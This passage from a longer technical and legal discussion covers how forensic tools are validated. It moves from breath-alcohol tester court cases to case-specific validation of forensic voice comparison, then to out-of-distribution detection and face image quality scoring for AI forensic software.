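As another condition, the court ordered a minimum breath volume of 1.2 litres for women over 60 and kept 1.5 for everyone else. It had evidence from a German study that women in their sixties blew 1.4 litres on average and women over eighty only 1.2, while men of all ages could manage 1.5. The court saw little danger of inaccurate results, since the machine would still reject a breath whose reading had not levelled off. It also barred prosecutors from using a low-volume error as evidence of refusal against a woman over 60, unless she had managed 1.5 litres on another attempt.

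Experts who examined the source code found two faults in the self-checks. The first affected only drivers who gave a third breath because their first two disagreed. The machine then had six readings but memory for only four, so one fuel-cell reading could be overwritten. If that reading was the lowest, the machine could report a higher one. The second fault was that Draeger had disabled a function that shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. The court found no evidence that this had produced false results but ordered the function restored.

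New Jersey never installed the corrected software. The state's Supreme Court excused this in its *State v. Chun* (2013) order because the new version would have made the statewide database of test results unusable. The state kept using the old program, with its doubled tolerance, and the court required people to apply the correct tolerance using worksheets.

### *State v. Cassidy* and the missing thermometer

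All these checks depend on correct calibration. In New Jersey a police coordinator calibrated the machine every six months, using alcohol solutions heated to 34 degrees Celsius, about the temperature of breath. The coordinator had to check each solution with a separate thermometer traceable to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, meaning that an unbroken chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, connected the thermometer to the national standard. If the thermometer read more than 0.2 degrees from 34, the coordinator had to abandon the calibration.

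In 2016 the state charged Sergeant Marc Dennis with skipping this step and falsely certifying that he had done it. Machines that Dennis had calibrated had tested 20,667 people. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that Dennis denied wrongdoing and had pleaded not guilty by the time the court ruled. One of those tested, Eileen Cassidy, had pleaded guilty to drunk driving solely because of an Alcotest result.

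In *State v. Eileen Cassidy*, Timpone (2018) wrote for a unanimous court that results from machines calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible. An expert had testified that a one-degree error would shift the alcohol reading by 7 percent. The opinion gives the example of a true level of 0.075 being read as 0.082, but that is a rise of about 9 percent, and a 7 percent rise would give 0.080. With either figure, a driver below the limit would test at or above it.

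The machine could not have flagged this error. Draeger had made and calibrated the other two temperature probes used in the process, so if its laboratory had worked from a wrong temperature, the heater, the probes and the Alcotest could all have matched and still been wrong. Brettell had added the NIST-traceable thermometer to guard against that. The state argued that ten things would have to go wrong at once for this to happen, but the retired judge the court had appointed to hear the evidence found that three fairly minor errors would be enough.

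The court excluded the results because the state had the burden of proving them reliable and could not say how large the added uncertainty was. It did not find that any particular driver's result was wrong. The burden of proof also decided the dispute over contributor counts in *Williams*.

Over 13,000 of the affected cases had ended in a finding of guilt, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court (2019). Noriega (2024), in *State v. Thomas Zingis*, reported that the state had still not identified or notified all the affected drivers. If prosecutors rely on an earlier drunk-driving conviction from the affected years, the court told them to look up the test in a spreadsheet of 236,664 records, find the machine's serial number and compare it with the list of Dennis's calibrations. They can do this only because the state recorded which machine tested each driver.

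Canadian law requires less proof of calibration. Courts presume that a breath result is accurate if certain conditions are met, including a calibration check. A certificate from the person who gave the test can prove the check, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*. In the case of a driver named Larocque, the majority held that prosecutors must disclose both the target value of the alcohol standard and the machine's reading of it. Canadian Lawyer's *SCC outlines proof prosecutors need to rely on breath test results* notes that the defence needs both numbers to see whether they are within 10 percent of each other. But prosecutors do not have to prove the target value, and the two numbers alone would not reveal an error in the standard.

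### Should the printout state its uncertainty?

A well-calibrated machine that passes every check still has some measurement error. Suppose the mean of a driver's readings is 0.084 and the standard uncertainty, the standard deviation of the error, is 0.004. The limit of 0.080 is then one standard deviation below the mean:

(0.080 − 0.084) ÷ 0.004 = −1

If errors follow a normal distribution and we use no other information about the driver, the true value has about a 16 percent chance of being below the limit. The printout shows neither this probability nor the 99 percent interval, which runs from about 0.074 to 0.094.

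In 2010 three judges of King County District Court in Washington State excluded any breath-alcohol result that came without its uncertainty interval. *Order Suppressing Defendant's Breath-Alcohol Measurements*, which concerned two drivers, Leslie Fausto and Brett Ballow, gave the example of a mean reading of 0.085 with a 99 percent interval of 0.0733 to 0.0961. The judges also found that the state kept machines in service if they read up to 5 percent high or low. A machine reading 5 percent high would show 0.083 for a true 0.079. The state laboratory measured each machine's bias and published it online, but corrected a driver's result only on request. In about ten months it had made some 650 uncertainty calculations, while police carried out 25,000 to 30,000 tests.

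A higher court reversed the order, and Appelwick upheld the reversal in 2013. The appeal judges accepted that every measurement is uncertain. But they held that forensic toxicologists generally accept results without uncertainty intervals, that uncertainty therefore affects the weight of a result rather than its admissibility, and that the defence must raise it. The state's witnesses knew of no other breath-test programme in the country that reported uncertainty. This reasoning lets a field's failure to report uncertainty count as a reason not to require it.

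The drivers had pointed out that Washington courts exclude a DNA match unless the expert says how often such a match would occur by chance. The court replied that scientists consider a match meaningless without that figure. Courts seem more willing to require a number that a profession already considers essential. Even so, by the time of the appeal the laboratory was calculating intervals for every machine and making them public.

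New Jersey accounts for uncertainty by reporting the lowest reading, cut to two decimal places. If a driver's four readings run from 0.075 to 0.085, the printout shows 0.07, which is under the limit. Jurors don't have to interpret statistics, but the method protects mainly against variation between readings, because a bad calibration could raise all four.

### What AI tools can borrow

Self-checks are feasible for breath testers because the machines measure one physical quantity and can fail in only a few known ways. A machine can be tested on a manufacturer's solution of known alcohol strength minutes before the driver blows. A DNA laboratory can also run a known mixture, but a correct result would not show how many people had contributed to a sample from a gun. Similarly, a face-matching program could pass a test on two clear photographs and still be unreliable on a frame from a car-park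 camera. The limits that breath testers set on the breath itself, such as its volume and flow, are a closer model for AI tools, but setting similar limits requires developers to know which measurable features of an input cause errors.

The agreement check can be hard to copy because it needs a new sample. A second breath provides one, but running a face-matching program again on the same photograph will usually repeat any mistake from the first run. If the police have a second photograph of the same person, using that would be a better test.

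A court could demand much of the same paperwork for an AI tool without understanding how its model works. The Alaska Department of Public Safety's *Breath Alcohol Calibration Report* (2026) for one machine lists the calibration range, 0.020 to 0.300 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath, next to the serial number. *Chun* required future software to print its version number on every result, allowed only the manufacturer to change the code, and required detailed public notice of each revision.

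## Voice comparison tested under the conditions of the case

Draeger could set the Alcotest's limits in advance because breath samples differ in only a few ways that matter. Voice recordings differ in far more, since the speaker may be whispering, shouting, ill or disguising the voice, and the recording may have been made over a mobile phone, in an echoing room or in a compressed format. No developer can test every combination, so forensic voice scientists have proposed testing the software for each case on recordings whose conditions match those of the recordings in evidence. This is probably the strictest method any forensic field has proposed for checking whether a tool works under the conditions in which it is used.

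An earlier method shows the reason for testing voice comparison under the conditions of the case. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta promoted comparing "voiceprints", printed graphs of the sound energy in speech, by eye. He reported that this identified the right speaker 99.65 percent of the time. As Yang, Zhang and colleagues recount in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), Kersta's tests used isolated words from recordings made at about the same time, and the right speaker was always among the candidates. A detective comparing a threatening phone call with a later police interview has none of these advantages. Speaker recognition scientists have since rejected the method.

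### From two recordings to a likelihood ratio

Most forensic voice comparison is still the work of linguists who listen to the recordings and measure the speech sounds, according to *From understanding to justifying*. Automatic systems are gaining ground. Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022), in *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, describe one that compares a questioned recording, of the unknown voice, with a known recording of the suspect:

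1. An analyst marks the passages in which the person of interest is speaking and leaves out noise and other voices.
2. Every hundredth of a second, the software measures the sound energy in 40 frequency bands.
3. A neural network condenses these measurements into 512 numbers, called an x-vector. The developers trained it to tell speakers apart on about a million recordings of some 6,000 people.
4. A statistical step reduces the 512 numbers to 120, keeping the combinations that best separate speakers in recordings like those in the case.
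5. The software compares the two sets of 120 numbers and computes a score. The score is higher if the voices are alike, and higher still if few other people sound like that.
6. A final step, which voice scientists call calibration, converts the score into a likelihood ratio.

To calibrate the system, the analyst runs many pairs of recordings through it, some from one speaker and some from two. In an invented case, 12 percent of the same-speaker pairs and 0.4 percent of the different-speaker pairs score about the same as the pair in evidence. The likelihood ratio is then 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30. If noise on the line makes different voices harder to separate, perhaps 4 percent of different-speaker pairs would score about the same, and the ratio would fall to 3. An analyst who calibrated on clean recordings would report 30 for the noisy case, which is ten times too high. Real systems fit a smooth curve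 to the scores instead of counting pairs, but calibrating them on mismatched recordings causes the same kind of error.

### A penalty for misleading ratios

An error rate is a crude measure of such a system, because it treats a misleading ratio of 2 and a misleading ratio of 2,000 as the same mistake. Voice scientists use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, instead. They test the system on pairs whose true status they know, give each ratio (LR) a penalty, and average the penalties:

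Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-speaker pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) for different-speaker pairs]

The penalty depends on the probability that someone who started at even odds would assign to the correct answer after applying the ratio. For a same-speaker pair, a ratio of 4 gives a probability of 4/5 and a penalty of log₂(5/4), or 0.322. The formula averages same-speaker and different-speaker pairs separately because a test usually has many more different-speaker pairs, which would otherwise dominate the average.

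Here are five invented results:

| True status | Ratio given | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 100 | log₂(1.01) = 0.014 |
| Same speaker | 10 | log₂(1.1) = 0.138 |
| Same speaker | 4 | log₂(1.25) = 0.322 |
| Different speakers | 1/50 | log₂(1.02) = 0.029 |
| Different speakers | 1/5 | log₂(1.2) = 0.263 |

The mean penalty is 0.158 for same-speaker pairs and 0.146 for different-speaker pairs, so Cllr, the average of the two, is 0.152. Lower values are better. A system that gave a ratio of 1 for every pair would never mislead anyone, but it would be useless. Its penalty would be log₂(2) = 1 each time, so its Cllr would be exactly 1.

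If the last ratio were 1,000 instead of 1/5, a confident error that would point to an innocent person, its penalty would be log₂(1,001), or 9.967, and Cllr would rise to 2.58. The system would then be worse than useless by this measure, despite four good answers out of five. With a last ratio of 2, a mild error, Cllr would be only 0.48.

### When the analyst should stop

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) sets out how to use such tests in a case. Its 13 authors included staff of the German federal police, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and a Dutch prosecutor's office, and seven more people endorsed it. Its recommendations are not binding, and they cover only results meant for court, not searches for investigative leads.

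The analyst first defines the relevant population, the group the unknown speaker would have come from if that speaker were not the suspect. The test speakers should represent that population. In each test pair, one recording should match the conditions of the questioned recording and the other should match those of the known recording. The laboratory can run tests in advance for conditions it expects to meet often, or run new ones for the case. Under the consensus, the analyst should stop if no suitable test data can be found. The analyst should also stop if the test results are poorly calibrated even after a calibration step is added.

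Both are forms of abstention that occur before anyone compares the suspect's voice with the questioned one. An analyst who follows the consensus and stops has no ratio to disclose, so jurors have no figure like the one in *Ortiz* to disregard.

A later check applies to the ratio itself. If the test ratios ran from 1/1,000 to 100 and the ratio in the case is 10,000, the analyst should suspect a mistake, perhaps because the test recordings did not match the case. This out-of-range flag could catch a mismatch that nobody noticed in the recordings.

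Morrison and colleagues argue for a lenient standard of accuracy, in which the only logical threshold for Cllr is 1, because any well-calibrated system that scores below 1 provides some information. On difficult recordings, such a system tends to give likelihood ratios close to 1, and several weak but independent pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. The argument depends on calibration under the conditions of the case, because otherwise the system can give strong likelihood ratios for recordings that support only weak ones.

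### A call to a bank's call centre

*A demonstration of the application of the new paradigm* (Enzinger, Morrison and Ochoa, 2016) works through the whole procedure for recordings like those in a real Australian case. Slides by Morrison and Enzinger, *A New Paradigm for the Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, give figures for a case with the same kinds of recording. A man had phoned a financial institution's call centre, leaving 46 seconds of speech with typing and other voices in the background. The police had a recording of the suspect from an interview in an echoing room with noisy ventilation.

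The analysts took the relevant population to be men who speak Australian English, and had good recordings of 231 of them. They asked listeners to pick out the men who sounded enough like the caller that a police officer might have sent their recordings for analysis. Police rarely ask for a comparison of two voices that sound nothing alike, so a test on randomly chosen men would have been too easy. The analysts then added noise, echo and compression to imitate the two recordings in the case, and cut the speech to match their lengths.

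The system was trained on 105 speakers and tested on 61 others, with a Cllr of 0.423, before it was used to compare the caller with the suspect. That comparison gave a likelihood ratio of 343, with a 98 percent interval from 25 to 4,599. A random man from the population would produce a ratio that high in an estimated 1 in 3,000 comparisons. That estimate is unreliable because 61 speakers make only about 1,830 different pairs. But the court could see how uncertain the ratio was, whereas a breath tester's printout does not show the uncertainty of its reading.

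Weber and colleagues ran similar tests before using their newer system in a case about women's calls to call centres. They tested it on 108 women, varying the telephone format and the amount of speech in the questioned recording. With 5 seconds of speech, Cllr was between 0.37 and 0.46, depending on the format. With 30 seconds it was 0.12 to 0.15, and beyond about 90 seconds it barely improved. A laboratory could use results like these to set a minimum length, much as the Alcotest has a minimum breath volume, or it could let calibration weaken the likelihood ratio for short recordings.

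They also tested the system on men, with recordings like those in the bank case and with the cleaner recordings of their own case. With about 45 seconds of speech, Cllr was 0.208 in the bank-case conditions and between 0.057 and 0.118 in the cleaner ones. A developer could truthfully advertise the lower figures, but they would mislead a court hearing the bank case.

### What mismatched data does to the ratio

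In a 2017 case in New South Wales, the questioned recording was an emergency call from a phone wedged under a mattress, and the known recording was a noisy call from a jail. A forensic practitioner modelled the suspect's voice from the jail call but the rest of the population from recordings of 71 men wearing headset microphones. The practitioner gave ratios between 1.6 and 5.5 for the individual utterances, but did not calibrate the output or report any tests under the conditions of the case.

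Morrison (2017), in *The impact in forensic voice comparison of lack of calibration*, rebuilt the system and tested it with and without two corrections:

| Recordings used to model the population | Calibrated? | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality | No | 0.957 |
| Same conditions as the known recording | No | 0.952 |
| High-quality | Yes | 0.877 |
| Same conditions as the known recording | Yes | 0.674 |

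The uncorrected version gave nearly every pair a ratio slightly above 1, whether the recordings came from one speaker or two. If the original system did the same, its modest ratios were hardly evidence against anyone. This version's Cllr was also below 1, so it would have passed on the Cllr threshold alone. Under the consensus, analysts should also check a graph of all the test ratios for bias, and the graph for this version showed it plainly.

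Morrison had criticised the practitioner's report during the case, so this was not a neutral test. It also used the bank-case recordings, because Morrison had no data that matched the recording conditions of the mattress and the jail, and had not been given the time or money to collect any. The test shows that the two faults can ruin a system, but not how badly they affected the result in the case.

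Calibrating on the wrong combination of languages can do more damage. *Automatic Speaker Recognition performance with matched and mismatched female bilingual speech data* (Nuttall, Harrison and Hughes, 2023) tested a commercial system on Canadian women who spoke English and French. When the known recording was in French and the questioned one in English, the Cllr was 0.073 after calibration on pairs with the same combination of languages, but 2.256 after calibration on English pairs. The system separated the speakers equally well both times, and with perfect calibration the Cllr would have been only 0.034. Nearly all the damage therefore came from converting the scores into likelihood ratios.

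Those errors mostly made two recordings of one woman seem to come from different women, which would favour a guilty defendant. The bias in Morrison's test ran the other way, so a court cannot assume that mismatched data errs in the defendant's favour. A mismatch is also not always harmful. When Nuttall and colleagues reversed the languages, calibrating on English pairs gave a Cllr of 0.0006, better than the 0.074 from matched pairs. Their recordings were read aloud in studio quality, so these figures are a guide to the effects of mismatch but not to accuracy in casework.

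Reuter and Jessen (2025), in *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials*, examined similarity scores before calibration. In a system trained mostly on English, recordings of two different women had an average similarity of 0.121 if both spoke English and 0.398 if both spoke Thai. An analyst who calibrated the system on English speakers and then used it on Thai speakers would probably overstate the evidence that two recordings came from the same woman.

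Even a test on well-matched data measures only average performance across speakers. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) cites a study of a forensic system that performed well overall but had a much worse Cllr for a minority of speakers. The analyst may have no way to tell whether the suspect is one of them.

### Cost, missing data and the analyst's judgment

Testing for each case is expensive, as Morrison's own lack of suitable recordings shows. Laboratories can spread the cost by sharing databases and by reusing test results when a new case is similar enough to an old one. Weber and colleagues suggest that five minutes of conversation per recording is usually enough, so money is better spent on recording more conditions than on making longer recordings.

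Some data will still be missing, and laboratories could fill the gaps with recordings from old cases, as *Collection and analysis of multi-condition audio recordings for forensic automatic speaker recognition* describes for German voice messages and phone calls. But *Voicing concerns* (2021) points out that data protection guidance leaves the status of forensic speech recordings unclear. Simulated recordings avoid the privacy problem but may not be realistic. Weber and colleagues found only small differences between simulated telephone formats. By contrast, *Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition*, a thesis that compared simulated calls with real intercepts, found a significant loss when formats did not match and stressed how hard real telephone speech is to imitate.

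Better statistics can help when matching data is scarce. In *Bayesian Strategies for Likelihood Ratio Computation in Forensic Voice Comparison* (2019), an ordinary calibration method often gave a Cllr far above 1 when trained on few scores, while a method that accounted for the uncertainty kept Cllr below 1 throughout. The second method can allow for having too few recordings, but it cannot detect when those recordings don't match the conditions of the case.

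The hardest objection is that the analyst must judge which differences between the test and the case matter, because no test set has the same phone, room, mood and accent as the case. In the case about women's calls, the lead analyst decided that two recorded telephone tasks were close enough to the speaking style of the real calls. An analyst could also reuse a convenient test report and call the conditions similar.

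Morrison and colleagues accept that this is a subjective judgment and want the analyst to tell the court so. But they argue that the analyst makes it before having a result to defend, and that a second expert can check it if the report describes the data. Where possible, the analyst should also measure the mismatch, for example in background noise or length of speech. Van der Vloed, Kelly and Alexander (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Device Variability on Forensic Speaker Comparison*, offer another check. They used speech recorded on several devices at once, so they could change the device used for the population recordings and see how much the ratios changed. If the ratios barely change, the analyst's choice of device matters little. This check covers one feature at a time, and only features that someone has thought to vary.

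Other practitioners object to treating this kind of test as the only proper one. Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, propose validating analysis by human experts mainly by testing the expert's competence. After Morrison criticised this proposal, *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) replied that insisting on a single acceptable way to show validity contradicted the consensus. The consensus does cover only systems that produce numerical ratios. But the results of a competence test may also hold only for the conditions tested, since an expert who does well on clear recordings may do badly on a muffled one.

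### Few rulings, and two plea deals

Courts have rarely had to decide whether automatic voice comparison is admissible. Morrison described three early attempts to use it. In England, the Court of Appeal refused to admit it as new evidence in *R v Slade* in 2015. The judges doubted that the system had enough data behind it or that the data reflected the relevant population. That year, a US federal court held a *Daubert* hearing in *United States v. Ahmed*, but a plea deal ended the case before the judge ruled. The New South Wales case also ended in a plea deal, before trial and before Morrison had run the tests.

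*Empirical test of the performance of an acoustic-phonetic approach* describes a 2012 case in New South Wales in which an expert gave voice comparison testimony without any demonstration that the method worked. The law there did not then require proof that a method was scientifically valid. Without such a requirement, the defence may have to pay for the test that the prosecution's expert left out.

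The consensus could make objections easier where validity is part of the legal test for admitting evidence. It was written to describe what the relevant scientific community generally accepts, and general acceptance is the *Frye* test and one of the *Daubert* factors. General acceptance helped the state in Washington's breath-test litigation, but here it would help a defendant whose opponent skipped the validation tests. Testing under the conditions of the case also resembles the similar-circumstances standard in the draft US Rule 707.

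Morrison adds that a court should ask whether a system performed well enough under the conditions of the case, not whether a better system exists. A better system nearly always exists, so a court that applied the second test would exclude almost everything. The consensus sets the scientific threshold at any Cllr below 1, but a court may require a lower value. Morrison thought a judge might reasonably exclude even the corrected system, which had a Cllr of 0.674.

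When courts exclude the software, some still let jurors listen to the recordings and decide for themselves. Lab Manager reported on a study that compared listeners with an automatic system, using a noisy phone call and an echoing police interview. The system did better than each of the 226 listeners. Morrison was the study's corresponding author and had helped develop the software and write the consensus, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

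### Cloned voices

Older validation did not cover synthetic speech. The consensus lists deliberate disguise among the conditions that affect a recording but does not mention cloned voices. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) found that a speaker verification system with a false acceptance rate of 0.01 percent for genuine speech often accepted clones made from only 10 to 30 minutes of the target's speech.

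The likelihood ratio also doesn't cover the possibility of a clone. In the bank case, the ratio of 343 was for the suspect against a man chosen at random from the relevant population, who is very unlikely to sound as much like the suspect as a clone would. If a good clone is as likely as the suspect to produce the sounds on the recording, the ratio between those two explanations is 1, however large the ratio against a random man is.

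The checks in the consensus would probably miss a cloned voice. A convincing clone should score much like the suspect's real voice, so its ratio would fall within the range of the test results. Yang and colleagues want developers to test their systems on synthetic speech and to limit claims about identity to conditions they have tested. If a suspect says the voice is a clone, the court would need evidence of where the recording came from, or a synthetic-speech detector tested on similar recordings and recent cloning software.

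## How software can detect an unsuitable input: statistical checks and face image quality

An analyst who follows the voice consensus has to judge whether the test recordings resemble the ones in the case. Computer scientists have spent about a decade trying to make software do something similar automatically, a task they call out-of-distribution detection. The "distribution" is the pool of inputs that the training data came from, so an out-of-distribution input is roughly one outside the validated range. A working detector could add an out-of-range flag to a result or make the tool abstain.

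### Why a program's own confidence is a poor guide

Many programs already attach a percentage to each answer, so the obvious check is to distrust low percentages. Imagine a program that sorts shoeprints into three brands. It computes a raw score for each brand, then turns the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

share for a brand = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all three brands)

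Raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the first brand 97.6 percent. The shares must add up to 100 percent, so the program divides that total among its three brands even when a print comes from a fourth. The formula also uses only the gaps between the scores. Scores of 1, −3 and −4 might mean that the print fits none of the brands well, but the gaps are the same, so the first brand still gets 97.6 percent.

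In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel reported that a program trained to read handwritten digits gave random noise a confidence of 91 percent. They also found that correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs, so the percentage carries some information. Two years later Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of neural network becomes almost certain of its answer for nearly any input far enough from the training data. As the input moves further away, the raw scores grow and the gaps between them widen. For example, doubling the shoeprint scores to 12, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 99.96 percent. Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far a real photograph can be from the training data, so the proof describes a tendency rather than what happens to every unusual picture.

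Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that uncertainty differs from unfamiliarity. A program may give two answers similar scores when a print from a known brand is worn, yet report 97 percent confidence in its answer for a crisp print from an unknown brand. They found that larger models, larger data sets and training on sample outliers do not remove this mismatch.

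### Trading errors for refusals

A flawed score can still help rank inputs. In selective prediction, the program answers only when its confidence, or some measure of input quality, exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors but increases refusals.

*AFID* (2026) reports search error rates for fingermarks, the often partial prints people leave at crime scenes. In one set of marks, the search program failed to rank the right finger first in 32.4 percent of searches. After the researchers discarded the 20 percent of marks with the lowest quality scores, the failure rate fell to 22.0 percent.

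For every 1,000 marks, that means 324 failures at the start and 176 among the 800 marks that remain. The 200 discarded marks therefore included 148 failures and 52 marks for which the search would have worked. A perfect score would have discarded 200 failures and lowered the failure rate to 15.5 percent. Whether avoiding 148 failures is worth losing 52 identifications depends on whether a better sample can be collected. A driver whose breath sample fails can give another, but a print left at a burglary cannot be retaken.

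### Distance from familiar inputs

Another check ignores the answer and asks how far the input is from the data the program knows:

1. The network condenses each training photograph into a list of numbers, much as voice software does with a recording.
2. The developer takes a fresh set of suitable photographs and measures how far each one's numbers are from the nearest training photographs.
3. The developer sets a limit that 99 percent of these distances fall within.
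4. The program flags any new photograph beyond the limit.

By design this flags about 1 percent of suitable photographs. How many unsuitable ones it catches depends on which features the network's numbers represent. A network trained to tell faces apart learns to discard much of the detail that doesn't help, so it may place a photograph with an unfamiliar and damaging defect close to ordinary ones. It may also place a photograph far away because of an odd but harmless feature. Li and colleagues object to distance checks in general because an input can be far from the training data in the network's representation without being out of distribution.

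### Disagreement among models

A face search has the same problem as the shoeprint program. Some face in the database is always the closest match, so if the person police want is not there, every candidate is wrong. One remedy is to run several programs and check whether they return the same person.

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tested this with ten face matchers and a database of mugshots. They treated a person as present only if all ten matchers put the same face first. They also blurred or shrank the probe images to imitate poor footage. With one photograph each of 12,926 men in the database, the results were:

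| Probe image | All ten agree, person in database | All ten agree, person not in database |
|---|---|---|
| Original mugshot | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| Reduced to 18 × 18 pixels | 78.1% | 3.6% |
| Reduced to 14 × 14 pixels | 27.7% | 1.9% |

When the matchers agreed on someone who was in the database, they were nearly always right, even with the smallest images. A score threshold set on good images did much worse. Similarity scores fall as images deteriorate, so with poor images the program reported almost everyone as absent and recognised fewer than 2 percent of the people who were present. Counting agreement avoids this because it doesn't need a score threshold.

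The right-hand column is the worrying one for a suspect. Suppose police run 1,000 searches with clear photographs and only 100 of the people they are looking for are in the database. The ten matchers would agree on about 100 correct names and 51 wrong ones.

The ten matchers had the same design and training photographs and differed only in their random starting values. Any two of them chose the same wrong man in about 35 percent of searches for someone who was not in the database. If their mistakes were independent, they would almost never pick the same wrong face out of thousands. Agreement from a similar program is therefore weak confirmation of a match. The test was narrow, since all the photographs were frontal mugshots of Black men, with no shadows or masks.

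### A p-value for a photograph

All these checks need a cut-off, and developers often choose it by trial and error. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn almost any score into a decision with a known error rate. To use it for detecting unusual inputs, a laboratory needs a score for how typical an input is, with low scores for unusual ones, and a calibration set of n suitable inputs that played no part in training. The p-value for a new input, in the form that *ConfHit* (2026) gives, is:

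p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score the same as the new input or lower) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose the laboratory has 99 suitable photographs and its program flags any new photograph with a p-value of 0.05 or less. If 2 of the 99 score no higher than the new photograph, p = 3 ÷ 100 = 0.03 and the program flags it. If 40 do, p = 0.41 and the photograph passes.

The method assumes that a new photograph from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. This assumption, called exchangeability, gives the photograph a 5 percent chance of being among the lowest five, whatever the score measures and however the network works. The check is useless if the calibration set is too small. With nine photographs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1, so a 0.05 limit would never flag anything.

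The 5 percent limit applies only to false alarms on suitable inputs, so the program may still miss unsuitable ones. For example, if the score measures only brightness, a well-lit photograph of someone in a mask will get an unremarkable p-value.

The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also only an average over all the calibration sets the laboratory might have drawn. With 99 photographs, about one calibration set in 20 would produce a true false-alarm rate above 9 percent, and a laboratory using such a set would have that higher rate in every case. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a method with a stronger guarantee that applies to the particular set in use.

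Conformal prediction can also produce a list of possible answers. The program computes a p-value for each answer and keeps those above 0.05. The list will contain the right answer at least 95 percent of the time, but that figure, too, holds only if the new input resembles the calibration set. For an out-of-range input, the figure may be badly wrong and the list will look no different, so a laboratory that relies on such lists needs a separate check on the input.

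### Why no detector catches everything

A developer usually has many suitable inputs but few examples of the unsuitable ones that will turn up later. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extended work from 2022 on whether a program can learn to detect outliers under these conditions. They proved that in several settings it cannot, however much data it has.

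Detectors can fail because suitable and unsuitable inputs sometimes overlap. A tested camera at dusk and an untested camera at noon might produce practically the same grey picture, and no detector that sees only the picture can accept it from one camera and flag it from the other. Even without overlap, every detector accepts some inputs it has never seen, so it would miss every unsuitable input in a hypothetical set made up only of those.

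Fang and colleagues found that some of the conditions behind their proofs may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that some of the negative results also depend on a strict definition of learning, in which a single amount of training data must be enough for every version of the problem. If harder versions are allowed to require more data, detection becomes learnable in several of these cases, though the developer may not know in advance how much data is enough.

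These results do not rule out detectors for specific defects. A developer can test whether a program catches 90 percent of photographs below a stated brightness, but not whether it catches 90 percent of all unsuitable photographs, because nobody has a representative sample of those.

### What a face quality score measures

Face recognition has the most developed checks for named defects. *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* (Busch, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "quality": the condition of the face or finger itself, how faithfully the picture records it, and how useful the picture is likely to be to a recognition system. A quality score mainly predicts usefulness, so a sharp, well-lit portrait can score badly if the head is turned away.

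ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, define such scores in a standard numbered 29794-5. It has one overall score and about 20 component measures. Some components concern the capture of the image, such as exposure, sharpness and compression. Others concern the subject, such as head angle, open eyes and anything that covers the face. The standard's reference software is Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ), which the German Federal Office for Information Security developed. It works in stages:

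1. It finds the face, locates 98 landmark points and rotates the picture to level the eyes.
2. It marks any covered areas and labels the regions of the picture, such as lips, hair and background.
3. It calculates the components. For an open mouth, it divides the largest gap between the lips by the distance from the eyes to the chin.
4. A neural network gives the overall score, from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good). Busch shows sample photographs with scores of 84, 61, 26 and 7.

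The components may be more useful than the overall score when the output is used as evidence. A defence lawyer who learns that the image was under-exposed and half the face was covered can ask the developer about its tests on similar images, which would be harder to do knowing only that the quality score was 26.

OFIQ has no built-in threshold for separating fit images from unfit ones. The *OFIQ* FAQ from eu-LISA, the European Union agency that maintains the software, explains that the standard sets none because the right threshold depends on the system and its use. A separate technical report is to recommend some. The designers had three uses in mind: photographs for identity documents, photographs for enrolment in a database, and live pictures for comparison with either. In all three, the subject is normally present and can be asked to try again, unlike someone recorded by a security camera.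 eu-LISA suggests that the software could also support human face examiners. But a check for motion blur, a common defect in footage, is still planned for version 2.0, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*.

The scores can also vary between groups of people. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) examined every measure in the standard by age, gender and skin tone, and identified algorithms that need attention. eu-LISA acknowledges that the exposure measures vary with skin colour and plans new measures. Until those are in use, a fixed exposure limit could make a tool abstain more often for some groups than others.

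### How error falls as poor photographs go

Researchers test a quality score by taking pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person, discarding the pairs with the lowest scores, and checking whether the share of missed matches falls. Joyce Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, illustrates this with eight pairs that score 97, 94, 74, 68, 57, 32, 29 and 27. The matcher misses the pairs that score 74, 32 and 27.

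| Pairs discarded | Pairs left | Missed matches | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Lowest one | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Lowest two | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Lowest three | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Lowest six | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The rate rises at the second discard because that pair, which scored 29, would have matched. The last failure has the third-best quality score, so removing it means discarding three-quarters of the pairs. If the quality score had ranked the pairs perfectly, discarding only three would have removed every failure.

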